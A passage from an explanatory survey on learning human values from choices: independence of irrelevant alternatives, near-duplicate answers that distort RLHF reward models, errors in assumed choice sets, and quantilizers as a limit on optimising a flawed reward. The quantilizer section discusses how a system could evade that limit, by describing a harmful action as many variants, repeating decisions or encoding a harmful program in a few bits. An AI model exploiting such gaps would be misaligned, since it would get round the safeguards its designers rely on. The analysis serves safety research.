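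The mistake follows from a property of the Boltzmann model called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available. Both probabilities have the same denominator in the Boltzmann formula, so it cancels and the ratio depends only on the two rewards. For the travellers, the true ratio of car to red bus changes from 1 to 2 when the blue buses appear, and the model can fit this change only by changing the inferred rewards.

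The polite guest also violates IIA, since adding a second apple makes her more likely to take the first. Unlike the travellers' choices, though, hers must be described in a finer vocabulary rather than a coarser one. The direction of the change helps to tell the cases apart, because a duplicate can only draw people away from options already on the menu. But an increase is not a reliable sign of values, since biases can also cause one. For example, shoppers sometimes buy more of a product when a slightly worse version stands next to it.

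Grouping the buses under a single entry called "bus" solves the problem. But if only the red buses had wheelchair ramps, the single entry would create a new problem by hiding a difference that matters a great deal to some travellers.

### Counting similar options as less than one each

Merging treats options as either identical or distinct, but most options are similar to some degree. Economists have therefore looked for choice models that account for similarity. In one such model, the attribute rule, which Bobu and colleagues build on, a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. A traveller picks car or bus with equal probability, and if she picks bus, she then picks one of the two colours. This correctly gives the car a probability of 0.5 and each bus 0.25.

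Their own model, LESS, extends the idea to robot movements, which vary continuously. For a finite list of trajectories it is

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where R(ξ) is the reward of trajectory ξ, s measures how similar two trajectories are in their features, and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ on the list, including ξ itself. The more neighbours a trajectory has, the less each of them counts. Applied to the buses, with a similarity of 1 between buses and 0 between a bus and the car, the sum is 1 for the car and 2 for each bus. Equal rewards then produce the correct shares.

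In the online study of routes around an obstacle, LESS predicted the share of people who went left much more accurately than the Boltzmann model did when there were three routes on the right. Only 37 people saw those routes, so the study is better evidence against the Boltzmann model than for LESS.

The choice of model also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. If many other trajectories resemble the demonstrated one, they add to the Boltzmann denominator and make it look improbable even under the right reward function, so the robot learns too little. If few trajectories resemble it, the robot learns too much. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from people who choose as LESS describes and 1,200 from Boltzmann-rational people. Inference was better when the learner's model matched how the people chose, so LESS helps only to the extent that real people choose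 as it describes.

They also had twelve people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Nobody can list every path the arm could take, so the robot has to compare the demonstration with a random sample of paths. One task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. When the robot learned from a single demonstration of this task, its inferences varied less from sample to sample with LESS than with the Boltzmann model if the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths, there was no significant difference. When the robot pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent results. The true rewards were unknown, so the experiment could not show which model was more accurate.

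The main drawback of LESS is that someone has to choose the features that define similarity. These need not be the features that people value. A person who only wants a short route may still think of all the routes to the right of an obstacle as alike. In a simulation, Bobu and colleagues hid from the robot two features that affected similarity but not reward, and LESS still did better than the Boltzmann model. They concede that LESS could do worse if a hidden feature made people see every option as distinct, because it would then discount options that people treat as separate.

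### Duplicate answers

Language models produce near-duplicates constantly, since one answer can be worded in thousands of ways. Developers usually train these models on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward function to people's choices between answers, then train the model to produce answers with a high reward. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed how near-duplicates can make this procedure favour the less popular answer.

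Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 percent prefer another. Everyone chooses from two equivalent answers of the first kind and one of the second. The two popular answers each get 30 percent of the choices, and the other gets 40 percent. The Boltzmann model then gives the less popular kind a reward higher by ln(4/3), about 0.29. If people had chosen between one answer of each kind, the popular kind would have had the higher reward.

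Xu and colleagues tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 generated short answers and GPT-4 generated longer ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who preferred the longer answers about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on choices between one short and one long answer picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases. When each training question came with one short answer and three long ones, accuracy fell below 50 percent. As with the buses, three similar answers that split 70 percent of the choices get about 23 percent each, less than the short answer's 30 percent.

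This can penalise a model for already giving good answers. Suppose the model that writes the answers produces the popular kind 80 percent of the time, and people choose from four answers at once. Xu and colleagues' theorem then implies that training will favour the other kind whenever fewer than about 66 percent of people prefer the popular kind.

Standard RLHF avoids this error if people compare only two answers at a time, but some other training methods do not. Xu and colleagues analyse one such method, inclusive learning, which uses the probability a model gives each wording as the reward. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings to an idea with 100. With enough data, each wording of the first idea becomes 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The model then expresses the first idea only about 13 percent of the time (15/(15 + 100)). Long answers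 have more possible wordings than short ones, so the method would tend to favour them. Xu and colleagues left a remedy to later work.

Duplicates can also affect standard RLHF with pairs when people disagree with one another. If every answer has its own reward and people compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by how often each one wins on average against the others. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. An answer's average depends on which opponents it faces, as in this invented example with three descriptions of Paris:

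| Description | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average | Average with food listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Art | 40% | – | 70% | 55% | 60% |
| Food | 45% | 30% | – | 37.5% | 41.7% |

Adding a copy of the food description moves art ahead of romance, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. These percentages can come from a population with divided preferences, but not from a single Boltzmann-rational person.

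Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard RLHF is vulnerable to both exact copies and near-copies of answers. They ask for a method in which adding a near-copy hardly changes the other rewards, and the near-copy gets nearly the same reward as the original. Their solution weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. It multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers.

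They illustrate the weights with three answers at corners of a square. The answer at (1, 1) starts with a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets about 0.395, while the other two answers lose little. In the Paris example, if the three descriptions start with equal weights and the two copies of food split one share, romance ranks first again.

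Procaccia and colleagues tested a version of this example in an experiment. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art. The rewards hardly changed under the weighted method. The researchers designed the case to show the problem, so it does not indicate how common the problem is in practice.

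The method requires a measure of distance between answers and a boundary for the space of possible answers. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas in practice an answer may appear in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping answers into clusters first, but then someone must again decide which answers to merge. They also assume that people value nearby answers similarly, yet recommended doses of 5 and 50 milligrams may be close as text while differing greatly in value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Procaccia and both of his colleagues co-wrote, acknowledges that the method shifts the designer's burden to "specifying when responses count as close".

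Another option is to avoid giving each answer a single reward. A maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory, is a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in majority comparisons. In a simulation from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard RLHF chose the majority's favourite of two answers, but switched almost entirely to the other when a third was added. The maximal lottery stayed with the favourite. Voting theorists also call this stability independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they mean a condition on a group's decision, not on one person's choice probabilities.

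Adding exact copies of an option does not disturb a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found the same weakness in three voting rules known for withstanding exact copies, when there are four or more candidates. But in his data from Scottish local elections, small deliberation experiments and figure-skating contests, the more alike two candidates were, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner.

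A small difference between two answers can also matter, such as when they are identical except for a line asking for the patient's consent. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a learned reward can rank such a pair in the wrong order even when one answer is better under every principle used to compare them, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

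Their simplest example needs only one judge. Suppose answers have two features, detail and honesty, and the judge cares twice as much about honesty. Answer B scores (0, 0), answer A scores (1, 0), and answer C, a near-copy of B, scores (−0.01, 0.01). The judge ranks A first, then C, then B. The learner looks for two weights that fit these comparisons and whose squares add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve A's large advantage in detail, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail. C then scores about −0.01 and ranks below B. The limit on the weights causes this error. With several judges, the error can occur without an explicit limit, because large weights worsen the fit wherever the judges disagree.

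Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward function does not always prevent the reversal, which can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. Balanced data does help, under idealised assumptions and for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair, the learned reward agrees with every unanimous preference, though it may still contradict a majority. Answers sampled from a language model are not balanced in this way, so a designer would have to select or reweight the comparisons.

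## What the person is assumed to have chosen from

A learner has to guess which options a person chose from, unless she was comparing options on a screen. A wrong guess can distort the inferred values even when the record of her behaviour is perfect.

### Options and what they mean

Jeon and colleagues call their general account of feedback reward-rational choice. For each kind of feedback, the designer specifies the options the person had and the grounding function that translates them into robot behaviour, as in the off-switch example. These are some of the other cases they cover:

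| What the person does | Options the designer assumes she had | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have made | The planned route, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | Any route that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
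| Praises or scolds | Praise or scolding | Praise: the route the robot took. Scolding: the route she expected |

A learner can infer something about what a person wants from the options they did not take, even when nobody lists those options. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay where it was. A learner can work this out by considering what other instructions the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues extend this idea to the type of feedback. Someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to push its arm or explain what is wrong, which suggests that stopping it was better than correcting it.

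Demonstrations are the hardest case because, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out, the framework taken literally needs a very large and possibly infinite list of routes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes the list manageable by treating each step of a demonstration as a separate choice among all the actions in the action set. The action vocabulary then also serves as the choice set, and the learner assumes the person could have chosen any action in it, including any she could not perform or never thought of. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise assumes that the learner has complete information about the choice set, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

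### The cheaper peanuts

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the danger with a shopper buying peanuts. The supermarket has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

Economists have found signs of this problem in real purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) studies households' choice of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim they would pay themselves. The paper assumes only that each household considered some minimum number of the deductibles on offer, whereas the usual method assumes it considered all of them. If there are n options and a household considers at least k of them, its choice must be one of its n − k +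 1 favourites. With five options and at least three considered, the household could choose its first, second or third favourite.

Under their model, more than three in four households made choices that make sense only if they had not considered every option. Once the model allows for this, the data fit a low aversion to risk, with at least a quarter of households close to indifferent to it. Earlier estimates of risk aversion had struck many economists as implausibly high, and researchers had responded by changing the theory of how people value risks. The insurance data suggest that the estimates were high partly because of wrong assumptions about which options people considered. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, likewise found that ignoring differences in what shoppers chose from can bias estimates of their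 preferences among breakfast cereals.

### Five ways to get the list wrong

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from wrong assumptions in simulation, where they could control both the person's real options and the robot's assumption about them. In each of four 20-by-20 grids, a robot starts in one corner and has at most 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, with lava of varying intensity on the way. The true reward depends on how much lava it touches, whether it reaches the goal and how many steps it takes. The learner is given the weight on the goal and has to infer the other two weights from one demonstration.

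For each grid, they collected every route that would be best under at least one setting of the weights. From this collection they drew random pairs of lists, one of the simulated person's real options and one of the options the learner assumed she had. The person demonstrated the best route on her real list. The learner then made its inference twice, once with the real list and once with the wrong one, and planned a route from each inference. Regret here is the true value of the route planned using the real list minus the true value of the other route. It can be negative, because a wrong list sometimes leads to a better route by luck.

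They sorted the errors into five classes with 24 cases each, six from every grid. "Best demonstration" in the table means the best route on either list.

| The robot's list, compared with the real one | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Typical effect on the learner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 | Too high |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 | Too low |
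| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 | Too high |
| Too long | No | 0.228 | 0.64 | Too low |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 | 6.38 | No clear pattern |

They left out cases in which the person did something that was not on the robot's list, since a robot could notice those.

The median regret was 0 in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to the quality of the route. The average in the last row is large because a few cases had very high regret. The highest was 24.7, half the total for all 24 cases in that class. The highest regret was 1.6 when the robot's list was too long and the person could not give the best demonstration, and 1.2 when the lists partly overlapped and she could give it.

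The robot infers the opposite of the person's preferences when her choice is the worst option on its list. Suppose she has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list contains her route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route she rejected, she appears to have picked the longest route with the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes long walks and lava. This cannot happen if the robot's list contains all her real options, because it then includes the worse route she rejected. It also cannot happen if her choice is the best of all the routes on both lists.

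The first two rows are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would give the same demonstration from either of two lists. If the robot loses some reward by using the second list when the first is real, it gains the same amount by using the first when the second is real. When both mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero. The losses and gains don't cancel for a designer who always errs in the same direction, as most do when they assume that people can demonstrate anything.

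Freedman and colleagues recommend erring towards a long list. This makes the disastrous overlaps less likely, and in their results a long list helped slightly when the person could give the best demonstration. But their most realistic experiment counts against the advice. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since people may take the word "goal" to mean the end. The robot's list also included one route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The person's best available demonstration was long and touched lava. The robot inferred badly wrong weights because it assumed she had turned down the lava-free route. Regret was 0.666, about three times the average for lists that are too long in this way. The peanut shopper's robot also had a list that was too long.

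### Assuming that people can do less

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. They work on robot arms for people with disabilities, who often cannot steer the arm as they want. Suppose a user wants the arm to carry coffee upright, but with a joystick she can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup. The usual learner compares her attempt with every path the arm could take, from spilling nothing to spilling everything. Most of those paths spill less than hers, so a robot deciding between "she wants the coffee upright" and "she wants it spilled" will favour the second for any β above zero.

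Jonnavittula and Losey prove what can go wrong when the person is perfectly rational, meaning she always chooses the best option she has. If the robot's list is too long, it may contain a path that is better under the true reward function than anything she can do. Her choice then rules out the true reward function, and the robot can become certain of a false one. If the list is too short, the robot at worst learns nothing, because the list contains only her demonstration, as with the single listed route in the first section. They consider this the safer failure.

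A robot that learns the user's options only from her demonstrations is likely to miss bad ones, because she is teaching the task and rarely shows actions that do it badly. Suppose β is 5 and she can either tilt the mug, which is worth 1, or flip it over, which is worth 0. In each demonstration, she flips it with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7 percent. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen a flip is at most 29 percent.

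Their robot instead generates alternatives to each demonstration. It adds small random errors to the path, and it also looks for a similar path that needs fewer joystick commands and another whose commands change less. The user could presumably have produced any of these with no more effort. Since the alternatives tend to spill more coffee than her demonstration, the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

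In four simulated tasks, Jonnavittula and Losey gave the simulated people various handicaps, such as being able to steer only one of three race cars at a time, and varied β so that they were not perfectly rational. The robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything was still overconfident compared with one given their real options, while robots that considered only a short list of options were more cautious. Ten students then taught a real robot arm to throw away rubbish, stack a marker and carry coffee, giving three to five demonstrations of each task. The robot that generated simpler alternatives estimated the reward more accurately than one that considered every path or one that only added random errors, and the students rated it higher.

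The study was small, and the researchers created the students' handicaps, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved sideways. It therefore shows that the method works when people really are unable to do what they want. The method cannot check whether a user really is unable, so the robot cannot distinguish someone who tilts the cup on purpose, to pour a little off the top, from someone who cannot hold it level.

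*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids listing the person's options. The demonstrators use a joystick that moves a robot arm along only a few axes at once, so the recorded movements are slow and broken into segments. The learner ignores the actions and scores each situation by how close it is to the end of the task. A situation t steps before the end of a demonstration scores δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1. When the robot tries paths that nobody demonstrated, it estimates their scores from the recognisable situations before and after. The robot earns reward for every increase in the score. On a real arm, it finished a task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that imitated the demonstrations.

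This works for tasks where only the goal matters. If the household robot from the first section learned this way, it would probably treat its owner's detour around the rug as another of the owner's limitations and go straight across it.

### Why the two recommendations differ

In the experiments by Freedman and colleagues, the simulated people always chose their best option, but the learner assumed that people make mistakes. The proofs by Jonnavittula and Losey assume perfect choices on both sides. A small example shows how much this matters. A person has three options, c, d and e, and the learner starts out giving equal probability to two reward functions:

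| | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

She picks c. If all three options are on the list, the Boltzmann denominator is the same under both reward functions, so the learner's belief stays at 50 percent. If the learner leaves out e and β is 1, her choice has a probability of 0.73 under reward 1, where d, the only listed alternative, is worthless, and 0.52 under reward 2, where d is nearly as good as c. The learner's confidence in reward 1 rises to 58 percent. If she picks c ten times in a row, it rises to 96 percent, though the complete list would have kept it at 50. Freedman and colleagues observed this overconfidence with short lists.

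When β is infinite, all that matters is whether c is the best option on the list. It is best under both reward functions, with or without e, so the belief stays at 50 percent. In general, a perfect choice rules out every reward function under which some other listed option is better. Shortening the list can bring reward functions back into consideration, but it can't rule out additional ones.

Even this guarantees lower confidence only if the learner starts out considering every reward function equally likely. If it started out 90 percent sure of one reward function, it would end up more confident with a short list of options that didn't rule that function out than with a long list that did.

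When the learner allows for mistakes, shortening the list can raise or lower its confidence. Leaving out e raised it, but in the first section's example, also with β at 1, leaving out the route across the rug lowered it from 73 percent to 50. The results of Freedman and colleagues are therefore averages over their particular lists, not a general law.

The kind of option on the lists probably matters as much as the noise, since Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations agreed with their proofs even when people made mistakes. Their simulated people had physical limits, so a long list added many options better than anything the person could do. Freedman and colleagues drew their lists at random. In their table, a short list makes the result 0.04 worse on average, while a long list makes it 0.04 better if the person can give the best demonstration and 0.228 worse if she cannot. On these averages,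 a long list does worse than a short one once about three people in ten cannot give the best demonstration. With 24 cases in each class, differences this small could be due to chance, but they suggest a designer should ask how often people fail to do what they want before deciding whether to risk a list that is too short or one that is too long.

The designer must also decide how much noise to assume, which affects how much the learner can infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. If the learner assumes only that these people's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, it can infer the best action in each situation but nothing general about how the other actions rank. Assuming Boltzmann noise allows general guarantees about the whole reward function. However, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know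 the exact value of every option, which real people do not.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off in making stricter assumptions about how behaviour reflects values. A stricter assumption leaves fewer reward functions that fit the data, but it adds error if it is false. The designer can measure the narrowing but not the added error. One strict assumption is that the person was perfectly rational and considered every option.

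### When people really do make random mistakes

Economists usually assume noise in both the person's choices and the model, and they have many choices to learn from. The case for short lists is stronger in this setting. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) explains a result that Daniel McFadden published in 1978. The result holds because Boltzmann-rational choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. With enough data, a learner can estimate a person's preferences correctly using only the choices that fall within a subset of her real options, but it cannot safely add options she did not have.

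In the example with c, d and e, suppose reward 1 is correct and the person can choose only between c and d. Out of ten choices, she would typically pick c seven times and d three times. If the learner wrongly lists e as well, each choice of c is neutral, as before, but each choice of d multiplies the odds in favour of reward 2 by about 2.5. After ten choices, it is 94 percent confident in the wrong reward function. The learner expects her to choose e often under reward 1, so when she never does, it infers that she dislikes e. With the correct list, the same choices would have made it 65 percent confident in reward 1.

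Crawford and colleagues measured this bias by simulating 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. The learner assumed that everyone always had all five. When one person in ten was missing a random option, the learner underestimated the weight people gave to the options' quality by 11 percent. The error was 36 percent when half of the people were missing one option, and 57 percent when three in ten had only two options each.

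If short lists of options are safe, a designer can build them from a person's past choices, since anything the person chose before was an option then and may still be one. Crawford and colleagues tried this with purchases of chocolate bars, listing for each purchase the products the same person had bought earlier. A few options are enough, so the learner does not have to wait for the person to reveal all of them, which Jonnavittula and Losey found hopeless. But the person's choices must vary, because someone who buys the same bar every day produces a list with one entry.

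Changing the list greatly changed the inferred values. With every product on the list, a typical increase in advertising appeared to raise a bar's value to the buyer by 53 pence, when the average bar cost 58 pence. With only the products bought in the previous year, it appeared to raise the value by 26 pence. Advertising can make people notice a product as well as like it, and a learner that assumes buyers notice every product has to attribute the whole effect to liking, as the robot did with the flashy peanuts. Nobody knows the true figure for these buyers, so the comparison shows only how much the estimate depends on the list.

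These figures come from *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022), which fixes a mistake in the original method. A short list is safe only if the learner would have used the same list whichever of its entries the person had chosen. If someone bought bar A and then bar B, the original method compared this sequence with every sequence made from A and B, including A twice. But if she had bought A twice, her list would have contained only A. The corrected method uses only purchases of something the person had bought before, and compares each with everything else she had bought by then. That list is the same whichever of those products she picks. The mistake did little harm in the original simulations.

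The condition matters for Jonnavittula and Losey's robot because the robot builds its list of alternatives from the demonstration. If the user had demonstrated one of the simpler paths, the robot would have generated still simpler ones to compare it with, so McFadden's result doesn't cover their method. Because the robot compares each demonstration mainly with clumsier versions of it, the robot may infer that users care about precision even when they don't.

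### When people's options depend on their preferences

A complete and correct record of everyone's options can still mislead a learner if people with different preferences see different options. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a cat three times in four and a dog otherwise. The rest are dog people, who do the reverse. Cat people see a menu of cats and dogs three-quarters of the time, and otherwise a menu that also includes fish, which nobody chooses. Dog people see the menu with fish three-quarters of the time.

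Dogs make up half of all choices on the menu without fish and 70 percent on the menu with fish. The fish has no effect on anyone's choice, but a learner that doesn't know which group each person belongs to might conclude that its presence makes dogs more attractive. If both groups saw both menus equally often, 62.5 percent of choices would be dogs on either menu.

Tomlinson and colleagues call this choice set confounding, and they prove that it can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every individual follows the Boltzmann model. It could also explain the behaviour in the previous section, where an extra option made an existing one more popular. That increase may happen because people care about the menu, as the polite dinner guest does, or only because different people were given different menus.

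Two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops show signs of confounding. Researchers often use these surveys to test models in which the available options affect people's preferences. Such a model fits the data much better than a plain Boltzmann model, but most of the advantage disappears once both models include the travellers' characteristics, and the rest is not statistically significant. The people who prepared the data worked out each traveller's options from those same characteristics. For example, they listed walking only for people who lived less than four miles from their destination, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household.

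One remedy is to reweight the data. The learner estimates how likely each person was to see the menu she saw, and gives her choice a weight inversely proportional to that probability. In the pet example, a dog person's choice from the menu without fish gets three times the weight of a cat person's, because dog people see that menu a third as often. The share of dogs on both menus is then the correct 62.5 percent.

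Tomlinson and colleagues applied this to hotel bookings on Expedia. Customers seemed to care a great deal about price in the original data, but much less after reweighting. This is probably because the website already shows people hotels that suit them in other ways, so they pick the cheapest of those. They might pay more for a better location if they were choosing from a random list. The data include no choices from random lists, so the researchers could not check this directly.

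Reweighting requires the learner to know what determined the menus. This is realistic when a recommendation program chose them using recorded information, but much less so when people found their own options by browsing. Reweighting also requires every person to have had some chance of seeing every menu. If a website never shows expensive hotels to customers it classifies as thrifty, those customers never choose from menus that include expensive hotels, so the learner has no such choices to reweight.

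## Sampling from the best human-like actions

A system that has inferred the wrong reward function can still behave acceptably if something limits what it does. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the strongest formal version of this claim. The designer supplies a base distribution D, which is the probability of each action in behavior the designer accepts, a utility function U for ranking the actions, and a number q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities under D add up to q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to D. With q = 1, it imitates D. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under D.

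Suppose the owner of the household robot walks around the rug in 60 percent of her recordings, around the sofa in 35 percent and across the rug in 5 percent. U measures only speed, so it ranks crossing the rug first and going around it second. A maximizer always crosses the rug. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10 percent of walks, made up of the 5 percent that cross the rug and an equal share that go around it, so it takes each route half the time.

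### The guarantee

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For actions wholly inside the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q. The action at the cut-off may fit only in part, so its probability is D(a)/q or less, and actions below the cut-off have probability zero. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and U leaves out. If c is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

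Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. If every crossing of the rug leaves a stain that costs 5, the owner's expected cost is 0.25 per trip, the 0.1-quantilizer's is 2.5 and the maximizer's is 5. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know that stains matter.

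Taylor also proved that no strategy gets more expected utility than a quantilizer if its expected cost must stay within 1/q times that of the base distribution D for every non-negative cost function. For any action, one such function puts all the cost on that action, so the strategy can take it at most 1/q times as often as D does. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

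The theorem assumes a single decision, a cost that is never negative, and a designer who knows nothing else about the cost. A designer who knew that U goes wrong mainly at the very top of its ranking could do better by cutting off the top as well as the bottom. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a plain-language introduction, suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles for this reason. Another commenter doubted that this would help much, because the slightly lower band would usually contain bad actions too.

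The bound also depends on the base distribution's average harm. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose each ordinary action does either 100 units of hidden harm or 100 units of hidden good, with equal probability. The harm and good cancel out on average, but the expected harm, not counting the good, is 50 units. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is then 500 units, which guarantees nothing because no action does more than 100 units of harm.

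### How the list of actions changes the guarantee

The theorem takes D as given, but how the designer describes the actions can change D. Suppose every label on a list gets equal weight, and U ranks one harmful action first.

| The list | Weight on the harmful action | How often a 0.1-quantilizer takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels, one of them harmful | 1% | 10% |
| 10 labels, one of them harmful | 10% | 100% |
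| 99 harmless labels and 10 wordings of the harmful action | 9.2% | 92% |

The factor of ten holds in every row. In the second row, a designer has merged the harmless actions into nine broad labels, and in the third, duplicated the harmful one. Neither change affects what anyone can do, but both make the harmful action look much more ordinary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with equal weights among the decision-makers it analyzes. With equal weights, D contains no information about what people do beyond what went into the list.

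A parent commenting on *explained simply quantilizers* said that his children earn points for trying new foods, and that the family argues about which trivial changes make an old food new. He asked whether a superintelligent system could similarly generate thousands of variants of a dangerous action. The reply was that the system can't add variants to its options, because it only selects from samples of a distribution learned from people. If people take the harmful action once in a thousand decisions, the total probability remains one in a thousand even if the action is worded in ten different ways.

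Human frequencies also keep the totals right when a designer merges actions, since the label gets the sum of their probabilities. But the quantilizer chooses only the label. Suppose the nurses on a ward ask and then give a pill 89 percent of the time, give it without asking 1 percent of the time, and otherwise wait. A 0.1-quantilizer choosing among these three actions gives the pill without asking at most 10 percent of the time. If the list has only "give pill" and "wait", whatever carries out the label chooses whether to ask. In many robots, this is a learned component called a decoder. If it asks before giving the pill as often as the nurses do, the original bound still holds, because multiplying both sides of the label's bound by the human share of each action gives Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q again. If it always takes the quicker way, it never asks, even though the quantilizer's guarantee for the label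 still holds.

### One decision or many

Suppose a nurse decides on a patient's dose five times in a day. Nurses choose the maximum dose one time in ten, independently each time, so all five doses are the maximum on one day in 100,000. Five maximum doses in a row are dangerous, but U measures only pain relief, so the maximum dose always ranks first.

A 0.1-quantilizer that makes each decision separately gives the maximum dose every time, because that dose makes up exactly the top 10 percent. Each decision raises the probability of the maximum dose by only a factor of ten, but over five decisions the factors multiply to 10⁵, and the dangerous day becomes certain. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses once among whole-day plans picks the dangerous plan at most one day in 10,000. It also relieves less pain, because it averages about two maximum doses a day instead of five.

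Making each decision separately is safe if the harms add up. If each maximum dose did a fixed amount of damage regardless of the other doses, each decision's expected damage, and therefore the total, would be at most ten times the nurses'. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* builds on this assumption. It studies Markov decision processes, in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and action, and treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. The best policy then needs no memory of earlier steps, and a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the assumption excludes the overdose, which comes from the combination of doses.

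Repetition also matters for an argument that quantilizers are really maximizers with limited output length. A maximizer that can output n bits picks the best of about 2ⁿ strategies. If D gives each of those strategies a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well, because the best strategy has enough probability to fill the quantilizer's top fraction by itself. Conversely, a few times 2ⁿ random samples from D very probably include one in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and a maximizer can specify it with only slightly more than n bits. A few bits can have large effects, since they might encode a short program for another computer to run.

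This is little cause for concern in a single decision at q = 0.1, which corresponds to about 3.3 bits, or a choice among ten plans. The first half of the argument also fails if D comes from people who would never type the dangerous program. But a hundred separate decisions at q = 0.1 add up to 332 bits, and a program can be shorter than that.

### When the utility function underrates actions

Assuming that hidden costs are never negative means that U may overrate an action but not underrate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. It defines true performance as U(a) + I(a), where I is everything the designer left implicit. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the average of I under D is at least −k, which can hold even if the designer forgot to mention a kind of harm, as long as the demonstrators mostly avoid it.

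If I never exceeds some number c ≥ 0, the expected true performance of a q-quantilizer is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

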